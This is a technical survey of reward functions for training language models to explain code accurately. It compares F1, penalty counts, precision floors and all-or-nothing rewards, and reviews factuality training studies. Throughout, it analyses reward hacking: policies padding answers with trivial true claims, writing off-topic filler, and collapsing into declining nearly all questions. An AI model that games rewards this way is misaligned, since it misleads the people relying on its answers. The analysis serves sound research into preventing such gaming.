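Adding a claim raises the policy's expected F1 if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1. SHORT has an F1 of 0.40, so a second claim raises its expected score even if that claim is only 21 percent likely to be true.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the general result for programs that assign labels, such as subject headings for medical articles. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by assigning every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues, 2013) had already derived an optimal threshold for the F-score, and *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) showed that a probability threshold is optimal for every value of $\beta$. For explanations, the same steps as above give a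 threshold of $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the best threshold for F1 depends on how well the rest of the batch is labelled, whereas with fixed costs for each kind of error it depends only on those costs. In their example, a label with a probability of 0.1 belongs in the output if it is the likeliest one available, but among many labels with a probability of 0.5, it would need a probability above 1/3. They also prove that a program that cannot tell items apart does best by giving the label to all of them. A policy with one guess per checklist entry, each only 10 percent likely to be right, would maximise its expected F1 by writing down every guess.

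The next table gives the thresholds for `capped_mean`, with its checklist of four entries.

| Rule | Second claim, after one true claim | Fourth claim, after three true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 67% | 50% |
| F1 | 20% | 43% |
| F-beta, $\beta = 0.25$ | 80% | 92% |
| Penalty count, $w = 1$ | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty count, $w = 10$ | 91% | 91% |
| Precision floor of 0.7 | 50% | any chance above 0 |
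| Precision floor of 0.9 | 50% | 75% |
| All-or-nothing | never | never |

Suppose the policy has correctly explained the skipping, the limit and the mean, and assigns a 60 percent probability to the function returning `None` when it has counted nothing. Mentioning this raises the expected reward under the equal-weight sum, F1, the lenient penalty count and the lower floor, and lowers it under the other four rules. Adding a claim never raises the expected all-or-nothing reward, because each claim multiplies the chance of a flawless explanation by $q$, which is at most 1.

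The precision floor of 0.7 has an odd effect on guessing. After one true claim, a wrong guess lowers precision to 1/2 and the reward to 0, so the policy should guess only if the new claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. After two true claims, that threshold rises to 67 percent. After three, a wrong guess leaves precision at 3/4, which is above the floor, so it doesn't lower the reward. The floor therefore encourages guesses like FULL's false claim about returning 0.

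Setting the limit over many answers would remove these jumps. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for single questions. It finds the confidence threshold that lets the model answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. Training then rewards the model for putting correct answers above that threshold and wrong ones below it. For code explanations, the equivalent would be to set a minimum precision for a whole batch, so that one false claim no longer determines whether a short explanation gets any reward.

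### Document testing and its large penalty

A penalty of 10 comes from Kang and colleagues' document testing experiments, which used a penalty count to pick out inaccurate comments, not to train a model. GPT-3.5 wrote the tests for its own comments, using the class's name, constructors and a few existing tests as a guide to setting up the right objects.

Their Bayesian score, passes minus $w$ times failures, treats every test as independent evidence. This is doubtful because three tests of one property tend to pass or fail together, and a missing file can make nearly all of a comment's tests fail at once.

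The researchers tried values of $w$ from 0.01 to 100. With the best values, those above 10, an accurate comment outranked an inaccurate one only 67 percent of the time, or 63 percent for StarCoder's comments. Filtering at one cut-off removed 46 percent of the inaccurate comments and kept 72 percent of the accurate ones. These results were useful progress in 2024, when none of nine existing methods had a statistically significant relation to accuracy, but they are too weak for a reward. Newer models would probably write better tests.

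The large $w$ is partly due to the labelling rule, which counted a whole comment as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. Suppose each comment makes ten statements, and tests pass for 95 percent of true statements and 20 percent of false ones. The pass rate for accurate comments, $p_1$, is then 0.95. If inaccurate comments contain one false statement each, their pass rate, $p_2$, is 0.875 and $w$ is 11. If they contain six, $p_2$ is 0.5 and $w$ falls to 3.6, even though the tests are equally good and only the meaning of "inaccurate" has changed.

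A $w$ above 10 therefore measures how strongly a failed test suggests that a comment contains at least one error. The weight in a reward should instead reflect how much an error harms the reader compared with how much a true statement helps, which the experiment did not measure.

### Padding, and limits on the penalty

Adding up points works for ranking finished comments but encourages padding during training. A trivial claim that is certain to be true adds a full point however large $w$ is, so at $w = 10$ ten of them offset one serious error. Appending PADDED's nine trivial claims to FULL raises FULL's score from −7 to 2, which is higher than SHORT's.

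The rules based on shares are also vulnerable, because the trivial claims raise FULL's precision from 3/4 to 12/13. Its F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.83. With a precision floor of 0.9, its reward rises from 0 to 0.75, even though it still contains the false statement. Of the five rules, only the all-or-nothing reward is unaffected.

Adding a count of claims to precision makes the problem worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward of this kind for long factual answers with $F$ supported claims out of $T$:

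$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

The logarithm makes each extra claim add less than the one before, and the last term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. PADDED still beats SHORT and FULL on the first two terms for any positive $\lambda$, so only the last term could stop it from winning. Even the first term favours length, giving SHORT 1/2 and PADDED 10/11 although both have perfect precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) also notes this incentive, though answers became less detailed in its own shortened rerun of the training.

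*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that models penalised for their share of false claims may either dilute their errors with true but low-value statements or shorten their answers. To counter dilution, it merges paraphrases and weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer. Merging paraphrases is sensible, but the weight doesn't measure usefulness. A low-value claim such as "The function takes two arguments" would keep nearly its full weight if the answer stated it as a plain sentence.

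To discourage the model from retreating into short answers, it keeps the penalty for false claims near zero while the reward for the medical task itself is below 0.75, and applies the penalty at nearly full strength above 0.95. This protects a model that is still learning, but it can lower the score of an explanation that improves. For example, if recall is the task reward, an explanation that covers three of the four checklist entries and makes four false claims scores about 0.75, because the penalty is near zero. If it correctly adds the last entry, recall rises to 1, the penalty takes effect, and the score drops to 0.50.

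A simpler cure for padding is to pay only for checklist behaviours while charging for every refuted claim. With $C$ for the number of checklist entries that the explanation states correctly, the score is

$$\frac{C - wR}{K}$$

With $w = 1$, SHORT and PADDED score 0.25 and FULL scores 0.50, and adding trivial claims to FULL changes nothing. For claims about checklist entries, the threshold is still $w/(1+w)$. Entries can also be weighted by importance. If the `None` entry counts triple both when the explanation gets it right and when it gets it wrong, the threshold stays the same, so the policy has no extra incentive to avoid the subject. The splitter may still turn a single error into two refuted claims and double the penalty, so the scorer should merge overlapping errors first. Claims outside the checklist can only lose points, which will discourage useful remarks that the checklist missed.

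The checker's mistakes limit how large $w$ can be in either version of the count. If the checker wrongly refutes a share $\alpha$ of true claims, a true claim about a checklist behaviour earns $(1-\alpha) - w\alpha$ points on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is $0.9 - 0.1w$, which is negative once $w$ exceeds 9. At $w = 10$, a policy that never made a mistake would lose 0.1 points per claim on average, so it would score best by writing nothing.

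### Groups with no flawless explanation

An all-or-nothing reward resists padding but wastes much of the training data. If 5 percent of the policy's explanations are flawless, the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains none is $0.95^8$, or 66 percent. In that case, all eight get a reward of 0, and the group provides no training signal.

| Flawless explanations | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
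|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% |

The last row shows that the same problem occurs when nearly everything passes. These figures assume that every program is equally hard. If instead a tenth of the programs have a 50 percent success rate and the rest never succeed, the average is still 5 percent, but 90 percent of the groups give no signal.

Groups whose rewards do differ carry little information. When 5 percent of explanations are flawless, most of these groups contain exactly one flawless explanation, which has an advantage of about 2.6, while each of the other seven has about −0.4. An explanation with one wrong detail among ten claims therefore gets the same −0.4 as one that is wrong throughout, whereas a graded reward would separate them. Similarly, Magomere and colleagues found that their claim splitter learned faster when they scored it by how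 close the checker's confidence came to the right verdict than when they used a pass-or-fail score that required every part of a sentence to pass the check. The confidence-based score also gave better macro-F1 on two sets of test answers, 72.7 against 70.9 and 64.9 against 58.9.

Mistaken verdicts add noise to the rare signal. Suppose each explanation makes ten claims, and 5 percent of explanations are flawless while the rest contain one false claim each. If the checker refutes 10 percent of true claims and supports 20 percent of false ones, a flawless explanation passes 35 percent of the time and a flawed one 8 percent. Because flawed explanations are much more common, they make up about four fifths of those that pass. The reward still favours accuracy on average, since a flawless explanation is over four times as likely to pass, but the policy needs many more samples to learn from it.

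Larger groups help, but at a 5 percent pass rate a group needs 45 explanations for a 90 percent chance that at least one is flawless. Another option is to discard groups with equal rewards and sample new ones, which at that pass rate means generating about three groups for each usable one. Shorter explanations and easier programs would also raise the pass rate, but training only on those would leave out the functions that most need explaining.

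*Baichuan-M3* changes the comparison instead of the sampling. During training on simulated consultations, it multiplies the reward of a faulty step by a factor below 1, then compares the result with the group's average reward, calculated before any such penalties. Faulty steps can therefore fall below the baseline even if every consultation in the group contains one. The same method would make flawed code explanations less likely, but it wouldn't give the policy a flawless example to learn from.

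### An all-correct test with a charge for thin answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, combine an all-or-nothing test with a small incentive to be informative. Their reward for a long factual answer is

$$f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

The first term is 1 if reference documents support every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty is 1 for garbled or meaninglessly repetitive text. The information density penalty penalizes a lack of detail. A language model sets it to 1 for an answer that is sufficient but adds nothing, 0.5 for one with some relevant extra information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one.

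For `capped_mean`, SHORT would score about 0.8 and FULL at most 0. An explanation that covered the whole checklist without error could score 1. PADDED might score anywhere from 0.8 to 1, depending on whether the judge counted its trivia as useful detail. Accuracy outweighs coverage, since even a minimal correct explanation scores higher than the most detailed one with a single mistake.

The density penalty only slightly softens the rule that adding a claim never raises the reward. If SHORT's one claim is certain, adding enough claims to move from the lowest density level to the highest gains 0.2 but risks the whole reward of 1. The added claims are worth making if the chance that all of them are true exceeds 80 percent. With five added claims, each has to be about 96 percent certain. The policy can also choose which five to add, and the penalty doesn't favor a claim about the `None` case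 over an easier one.

When every answer in a group contains an error, the first term is 0 for all of them, so the rewards depend only on detail and format. A detailed false answer gets 0 and a bare false one gets −0.2 because of the penalty, which trains the policy to add detail whether or not it is true. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, these small differences produce advantages as large as those between true and false answers. A scorer for explanations could avoid this by first discarding groups in which no answer passed the claim test, and only then applying the density penalty.

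Wang and colleagues reduced the number of such groups through their choice of questions. For answers written without reference documents, they started from quiz questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. For code, one could similarly sample several explanations of each program before training and keep the programs on which the policy sometimes succeeds.

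They added the density penalty because models had learned to avoid errors by writing very brief or uninformative answers, but their trained models still made fewer claims than before training. They also tried two replacements. For one, a judge decided whether the new answer was more informative than the untrained model's. The other was the ratio of the number of claims in the two answers, which made answers longer but clearly less accurate. All three measure detail in general. A behaviour checklist would be a better basis for the penalty because it specifies which details matter.

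### Matching the rule to the cost of an error

F1 suits explanations for a reader who has the code open and wants a first overview. That reader can check a wrong statement in a moment, and a correct one saves time, so it makes sense to accept claims that are somewhat less likely to be true than false, as F1 does. Its threshold for accepting a claim never exceeds a 50 percent chance of being true, so it never penalizes a false claim more than it rewards a true one. That makes it a poor choice for documentation that people rely on without opening the source.

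For those readers, the checklist version of the penalty count is better, because $w$ directly sets the penalty for an error and the threshold is the same for short and long explanations. People who know the code can find a suitable $w$ by comparing pairs of explanations. Preferring SHORT to FULL implies a $w$ above 2, and judgements of other pairs will narrow the range.

The starting model's accuracy also limits $w$. If 80 percent of its claims about checklist behaviour are right, the average claim loses points once $w$ exceeds 4, and the policy may learn to say very little, as happened with heavy penalties in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics task. It is safer to start below that limit and raise $w$ as accuracy improves.

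*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward for single answers of 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if the model declines and $-\lambda$ if the answer is wrong. It recommends choosing $\lambda$ by experiment, based on how often the model is wrong and how often it declines on held-out questions. Stating the penalty in the prompt had almost no effect on leading models of the time. Models trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to several. For explanations, this favours training a separate model for each penalty over asking one model to adjust to the penalty in its prompt.

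An all-or-nothing reward suits explanations that a single error would make unusable, such as those published in documentation without review. It also needs a very accurate checker and a policy that already writes flawless explanations fairly often. Training could start with the checklist count and switch to the all-or-nothing reward once about half of the samples pass, when almost every group of eight would contain both passes and failures. Training should keep a separate reward for coverage after the switch, since SHORT is also flawless.

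A precision floor suits an organisation that must meet a fixed accuracy target across many explanations, provided it applies the floor to the whole batch and counts only claims that matter. A weighted sum of precision and recall is easy to adjust, but its weights are hard to justify for any particular level of harm from errors, because how certain a claim must be to be worth including changes with the length of the explanation.

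The checklist count is the best starting point for most code explanations because its penalty for an error is explicit and trivial claims can't offset a false one, although no one appears to have trained a model on it. If accuracy is 80 percent, as assumed above, and readers prefer SHORT to FULL, a reasonable first value for $w$ is 3, which means the policy should make a claim only when it is at least 75 percent sure.

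## What models learn when trained on claim scores

The experiments in this section trained models to write factual answers, such as biographies, and checked the claims against web pages instead of traces. Two differences limit how far the results apply to code explanations. A model writing a biography relies on what it learned in training, whereas a model explaining a function has the whole program in its prompt, so its mistakes come mostly from misreading the code. Web searches also fail to find evidence for many true claims, while a complete trace is enough to confirm or refute most claims about the run it records.

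### Adding detail and relevance to precision

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* starts from $F/(T+1)$, which is close to precision, and adds a detail term, $\lambda \log(1+F)$, and a relevance bonus, $\mu$, for beating a reference answer. Researchers at Meta used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, the best of ten for each of 3,000 questions, then ran GRPO on another 4,000 questions with four answers per group. The original model wrote the reference answers and judged whether each new answer was better. VeriScore, which counted the claims, originally took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

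The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the final comparisons with the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance, $\mu = 0.1$ | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
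| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than the trained model's. Adding the detail term raised the trained model's precision further but lowered its win rate further. The model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

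The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50 percent and lowered precision by less than two points. But with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model wrote 88 percent more supported claims than before training, and its win rate fell to 45.7 percent despite the bonus.

The paper warns that a reward for precision makes answers shorter, but its table doesn't show this. The imitation stage reduced supported claims to 17.5 per answer, and GRPO with the precision reward then raised them to 30.0. This is likely because the researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At a precision of 70 percent, an answer with 10 claims scores 7/11, or 0.64, and one with 40 claims scores 28/41, or 0.68. The detail term at $\lambda = 0.01$ adds only 0.013 for the same increase in length. The experiment therefore didn't test plain precision, so it doesn't weaken the argument that plain precision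 encourages a model to say little.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. DPO reached a precision of 67.8 percent but won only 37.8 percent of comparisons. The researchers ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone, so the closest comparison is GRPO with the precision reward, which won 43.5 percent. They present DPO's result as evidence for training on fresh answers with the full reward, but most of the gap between DPO and the best GRPO model comes from the relevance bonus.

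For `capped_mean`, with unsettled claims dropped, the first term is 0.50 for SHORT, 0.60 for FULL and 0.91 for PADDED. A bonus of 0.1 couldn't put FULL ahead of PADDED even if the judge always preferred FULL. Padding gains less in long factual answers. Adding nine trivial claims to an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported raises the first term only from 0.73 to 0.78, and a bonus of 0.1 can outweigh that gain. Explanations of small functions are short, so they would need a bonus above 0.3 or a different first term.

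The incentive to pad should carry over to traces, because it comes from the formula, not the source of the evidence. The padding would look different, though. Running `capped_mean` can't support general remarks about the history of Python, so a policy would gain more from trivial claims about the program, like PADDED's. The relevance bonus is less likely to carry over unchanged. Its judge compares two texts without running anything, so it might prefer a fluent explanation with a false return value to a clumsy correct one. The Meta researchers also didn't check their win rates against human preferences. For code, a behaviour checklist is a more reliable measure of relevance.

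### An all-or-nothing reward for whole answers

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward with only two values, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance. During training, a search program picked the eight passages most similar to the answer, and another model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them. The reward was 0 if Qwen3-32B found a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so omissions and claims that the passages didn't cover didn't count as errors.

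They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and compared Binary RAR with several alternatives. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the share of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is adjusted for length.

| Training | Error rate in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
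|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore rankings | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced errors slightly more than the VeriScore reward, and it avoided the large drop on AlpacaEval. The difference in errors was wider on Qwen3-4B, where they fell from 66.2 percent to 37.7 percent with Binary RAR and to 46.9 percent with VeriScore. Rewarding overall quality made Qwen3-8B's answers less accurate, which is a reason to keep any overall-quality term in the reward small.

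Biographies became much shorter but lost almost no correct information. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The reward would have let the model switch to claims that no document covered, but the evaluation counted those as incorrect, so such a switch can't explain the improvement.

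The model also seems to have kept knowledge that it no longer stated. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2 percent of the time after training. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it got 20.6 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent before training. A similar test would be useful for code. If a trained model leaves the `None` case out of its explanation of `capped_mean`, asking it what the function returns for a list of negative numbers would show whether it had that information.

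Binary RAR gives a binary score and judges the text as a whole, while VeriScore splits the text into claims, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the binary score. Chen and colleagues tried three versions in between. The first turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a pass mark of 0.5. The second rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted. The third replaced the verdict on the whole text with a rating from 0 to 10. In each case, the model learned to raise its reward in ways that made its answers worse. They conclude that a good reward needs both a whole-text judgement and a binary score.

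That conclusion is premature, because a pass mark of 0.5 is very lenient. FULL would pass with three of its four settled claims supported. The experiment did not test a reward that splits the text into claims and gives 1 only if the checker refutes none of them, as an all-or-nothing reward based on traces would. Such a reward might penalize long explanations more than a single judgement of the whole text does, because each claim adds another chance of a false alarm. The finding that correct claims survive training may therefore not carry over to claim-by-claim trace checks unless those checks are very accurate.

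The VeriScore reward in this comparison also had no relevance bonus. Its drop on AlpacaEval resembles the one *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reported when rewarding precision alone, which adding the bonus reversed. The result counts against rewarding precision alone, but it doesn't show that graded rewards do worse than all-or-nothing ones.

### When a model learns to say very little

An all-or-nothing reward gives a policy no reason to add a claim, yet the biographies kept nearly all their correct ones. The KL penalty helps to explain why. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the starting model is $\pi_0$, the ideal policy gives each answer $y$ a probability of

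$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With an all-or-nothing reward, every passing answer has $r = 1$, so the probabilities of all passing answers grow by the same factor. At $\beta = 0.001$ this factor is so large that the failing answers practically disappear, leaving the starting model's passing answers in their original proportions.

Suppose a model writes full explanations 90 percent of the time and short ones 10 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the full ones and 90 percent of the short ones pass. Out of 100 explanations, 18 full ones and 9 short ones pass. The share of full explanations falls from 90 percent to 67 percent, a clear shift towards brevity, though most of the explanations that pass are still full ones.

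With a graded reward, by contrast, if one style of answer scores just 0.05 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{50}$ at $\beta = 0.001$. The ideal policy would then write almost only in the highest-scoring style, even if its higher score came from a quirk of the checker. This fits the drop on AlpacaEval under the VeriScore reward.

Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and it can go wrong. Chen and colleagues report that with $\beta = 0.001$ a model learned to earn the reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval results fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. Under the formula, both values should give almost the same policy, so the collapse probably comes from the order in which the model learns. Short answers pass more often, so early updates make them more common. Once every answer in a group is short, the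 next update has no long passing answer to reinforce, and a weak penalty does little to bring long answers back.

The paper doesn't settle how strong the penalty has to be. Its main Qwen3-8B run used a $\beta$ of 0.001 without collapsing, while the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, and the description of the collapse doesn't name the model. The researchers also stopped training whenever a general benchmark score fell by more than 10 percent. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a finished run look safer on the benchmarks used to decide when to stop. Anyone who adopts this stopping rule for code explanations should use different programs for stopping and for the final evaluation.

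*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, found a more extreme case when it repeated the training of five factuality methods. One of them, KnowRL, trains a model on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $3p - 1$ points on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below 2/3. By the end of four of the five KnowRL runs, the model declined 97 to 100 percent of the questions. In the fifth, it declined about 0.2 percent.

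All five runs used the same rule to reward correct, wrong and declined answers. The successful run first trained the model to imitate example answers, and it used the learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, which is a tenth of the rate in the paper's published code. Runs that lacked either of these collapsed. A reward can therefore strongly favor declining to answer without the policy learning to do so, and a successful small trial doesn't show that the reward is safe. The same should apply to trace-based rewards, since this concerns how training responds to an incentive, not how the checker reaches its verdicts.

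A badly chosen measure can hide the fact that a model has learned to decline most questions. On 500 questions, KnowRL's published model appeared to improve on its starting model, from 2.0 to 5.7 percent accuracy, but this figure leaves out declined questions. The share of questions declined had risen from 10 to 93 percent, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two. Precision alone would hide the same failure in code explanations, so it is important to track throughout training how many checklist behaviours the explanations cover.

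### How much padding the reward causes

The October 2026 study also repeated Meta's training, with far less success. The table compares its results with Meta's published ones on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied factual requests.

| | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | Alpaca-Fact precision | Supported claims per Alpaca-Fact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, before and after | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
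| Repeated, before and after | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 |

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* concludes that none of the five methods clearly beats the untrained model. For Meta's method, the evidence is too weak to overturn the original result. The paper's repeat of Meta's training ran for 400 steps, about 11 percent of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model therefore learned little from the reward, so the repeat can't show what the reward teaches. The paper itself says the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method. Meta's figures remain the better guide to full training, although none of these studies has reproduced them.

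The relevance bonus also had different effects in the two studies. The first repeat left it out by mistake, and a second repeat that included it gave nearly the same results. In Meta's experiment, the bonus raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 percent. The short training probably explains this difference too.

Both studies found the same kind of off-topic answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from the first repeat wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. VeriScore rated nearly all of the answer's claims as supported, so the precision term was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

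The October study calls a claim "filler" if it is supported but irrelevant to the request. Filler appeared in 36 percent of the biographies from the model trained with the relevance bonus, and the reward rose with the amount of filler. The untrained model wrote about as much filler, which suggests that the trained model had not learned to exploit the reward, although the paper treats the filler and its link to the reward as a sign that it had.

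| | Supported claims per biography | Of these, filler | Supported claims per Alpaca-Fact answer | Of these, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained model | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

After training, filler had fallen from 12 to 11 percent of supported claims on biographies but risen from 20 to 25 percent on Alpaca-Fact. These figures are probably too high. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55 percent of the model's "irrelevant" labels. The measurements show that the reward gives credit for padding, but not that this short training run produced it. Meta's ablation is stronger evidence that training can produce padding, because the win rate there fell as the weight on detail rose.

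A project that trains on trace verdicts should therefore count the true claims outside the checklist before training and again after each stage. Measuring each stage separately can also keep researchers from blaming the reward for changes that another stage caused. In the October study, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 41.6 percent to 23.1 percent after Meta's full procedure, but it had already fallen to 23.6 percent after the imitation stage, before the model had received any reward.

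Noise in the claim counts makes small changes in padding hard to interpret. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. Traces wouldn't help with this, since a language model would still have to split each explanation into claims, but they would help with variation in the evidence. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and changed how those models ranked. A fixed set of recorded runs would give every explanation of a program the same evidence, although the scores would still depend on which runs were chosen.

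### A second comparison of the two rewards

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, tested the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR on four models. It reports VeriScore's F1, averaged over five sets of questions. F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
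| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Results under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Only the Llama model improved substantially, and neither reward made much difference on the smaller Qwen models. This conflicts with the large gains that Chen and colleagues reported for the same two models.

A difference in measures can't easily explain the conflict. Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies rose from about 0.35 to 0.51 when calculated from the original counts with a target of 20 supported claims. In the May 2026 comparison, it went from 0.399 to 0.401.

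Each paper proposes a method and reports that it beat the competing methods in the paper's own experiments, so neither study is a neutral test. The original result shows what Binary RAR achieved with a KL weight and stopping rule that its developers chose for it. The later comparison covers more models and is a good reason not to expect the same gain elsewhere. The comparison doesn't contradict the difference on AlpacaEval, because supported claims count fully toward F1 even when they are irrelevant.

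These results don't settle whether trace-based rewards should be graded or all-or-nothing. The two kinds of scoring gave similar accuracy in most comparisons. Answer quality differed more, but that difference came from a graded reward with no relevance term. A reward that counts checklist behaviours and penalises errors is also graded, but it gives no credit for irrelevant claims, so the VeriScore reward's poor AlpacaEval results don't predict how a checklist reward would perform.

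### Learning from scores without a reward

The best results in *Only Say What You Know* come from a method that scores each step of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, without reducing the answer's claim scores to one number. VeriScore calculates the share of supported claims in each step, and the step is labeled reliable if this share reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. The model being trained learns by imitation to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

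In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the precision of the answers from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. Training on the rewritten answers raised the average F1 of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8. For the two smaller Qwen models, the full method adds further training by a larger one. It also shortened the answers of all three Qwen models by 56 to 63 percent. Since F1 still rose, most of the missing text was probably unsupported or went beyond the target number of claims. A similar reduction in code explanations would still need checking, in case it removed the edge cases.

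Traces could improve on this method because they often contain the correction as well as the error. Suppose a reasoning step states that `capped_mean` returns 0 when it has counted nothing. Deleting the statement would leave that case out of the explanation. Run B recorded the actual return value, so the rewriting model could replace 0 with `None`, and the policy would learn from a complete explanation. Although a scorer has to prevent silent corrections, a training example needs them. The corrected text would need another trace check, since rewriting can introduce new errors. In the May 2026 paper's check, about 4 percent of the rewritten answers contained something that the original answer and reasoning didn't fully support.

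## Fixed questions from the trace instead of counted claims

The rewards in the training experiments let the policy choose which statements were scored, and this made most ways of cheating possible. A policy can leave out behaviour that is hard for it to explain, or add claims that are certain to be true. An alternative is to draw questions from the trace and score the model's answers. A true statement that answers none of the questions then earns no reward, and an unanswered question counts as an error. The trace also contains the exact answer to each question, so the scorer doesn't have to split text into claims or use another model to judge them.

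As with recall, a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one, so the model maximizes its score by always answering, however unsure it is. This is harmless when the answers are used only for training, but a wrong guess in an explanation can mislead someone, so the score would also need to penalize wrong answers more than missing ones.

### Questions about single steps

*ExecVerify* uses two kinds of question. The first is about a variable's new value and type, whenever a statement changes the variable. The second is about which line runs next, whenever a statement is an `if`, `while` or `for`, or the program jumps back to an earlier line. For Run A of `capped_mean`, one question would be the value and type of `total` after `total += value` runs for the second time (`10; int`), and another would be which line follows `if count == limit:` the third time it runs (`break`).

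The model answers up to ten of these questions per program, 7.8 on average, and also predicts the return value. If $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct return value and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{trace}}$ is the share of trace questions answered correctly, the reward is

$$R = 2\left((1-\alpha)R_{\text{out}} + \alpha R_{\text{trace}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct return value and six correct answers out of eight give a reward of 1.75. If every attempt in a GRPO group gets the return value wrong, the trace questions can still separate better attempts from worse ones. This matters because the researchers kept only programs whose output the untrained model predicted correctly at most three times in ten.

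They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with and without the trace questions, after the same imitation stage in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks. In CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench-Exec, the model predicts a program's output, and in CRUXEval it also finds an input that would produce a given output. In REval, it answers questions about steps within a run.

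| Test | Final answers only | With trace questions |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, output | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| CRUXEval, input | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench-Exec, output | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| REval, whether a line runs | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| REval, variable values and types | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| REval, next line | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| REval, output | 82.3 | 83.2 |
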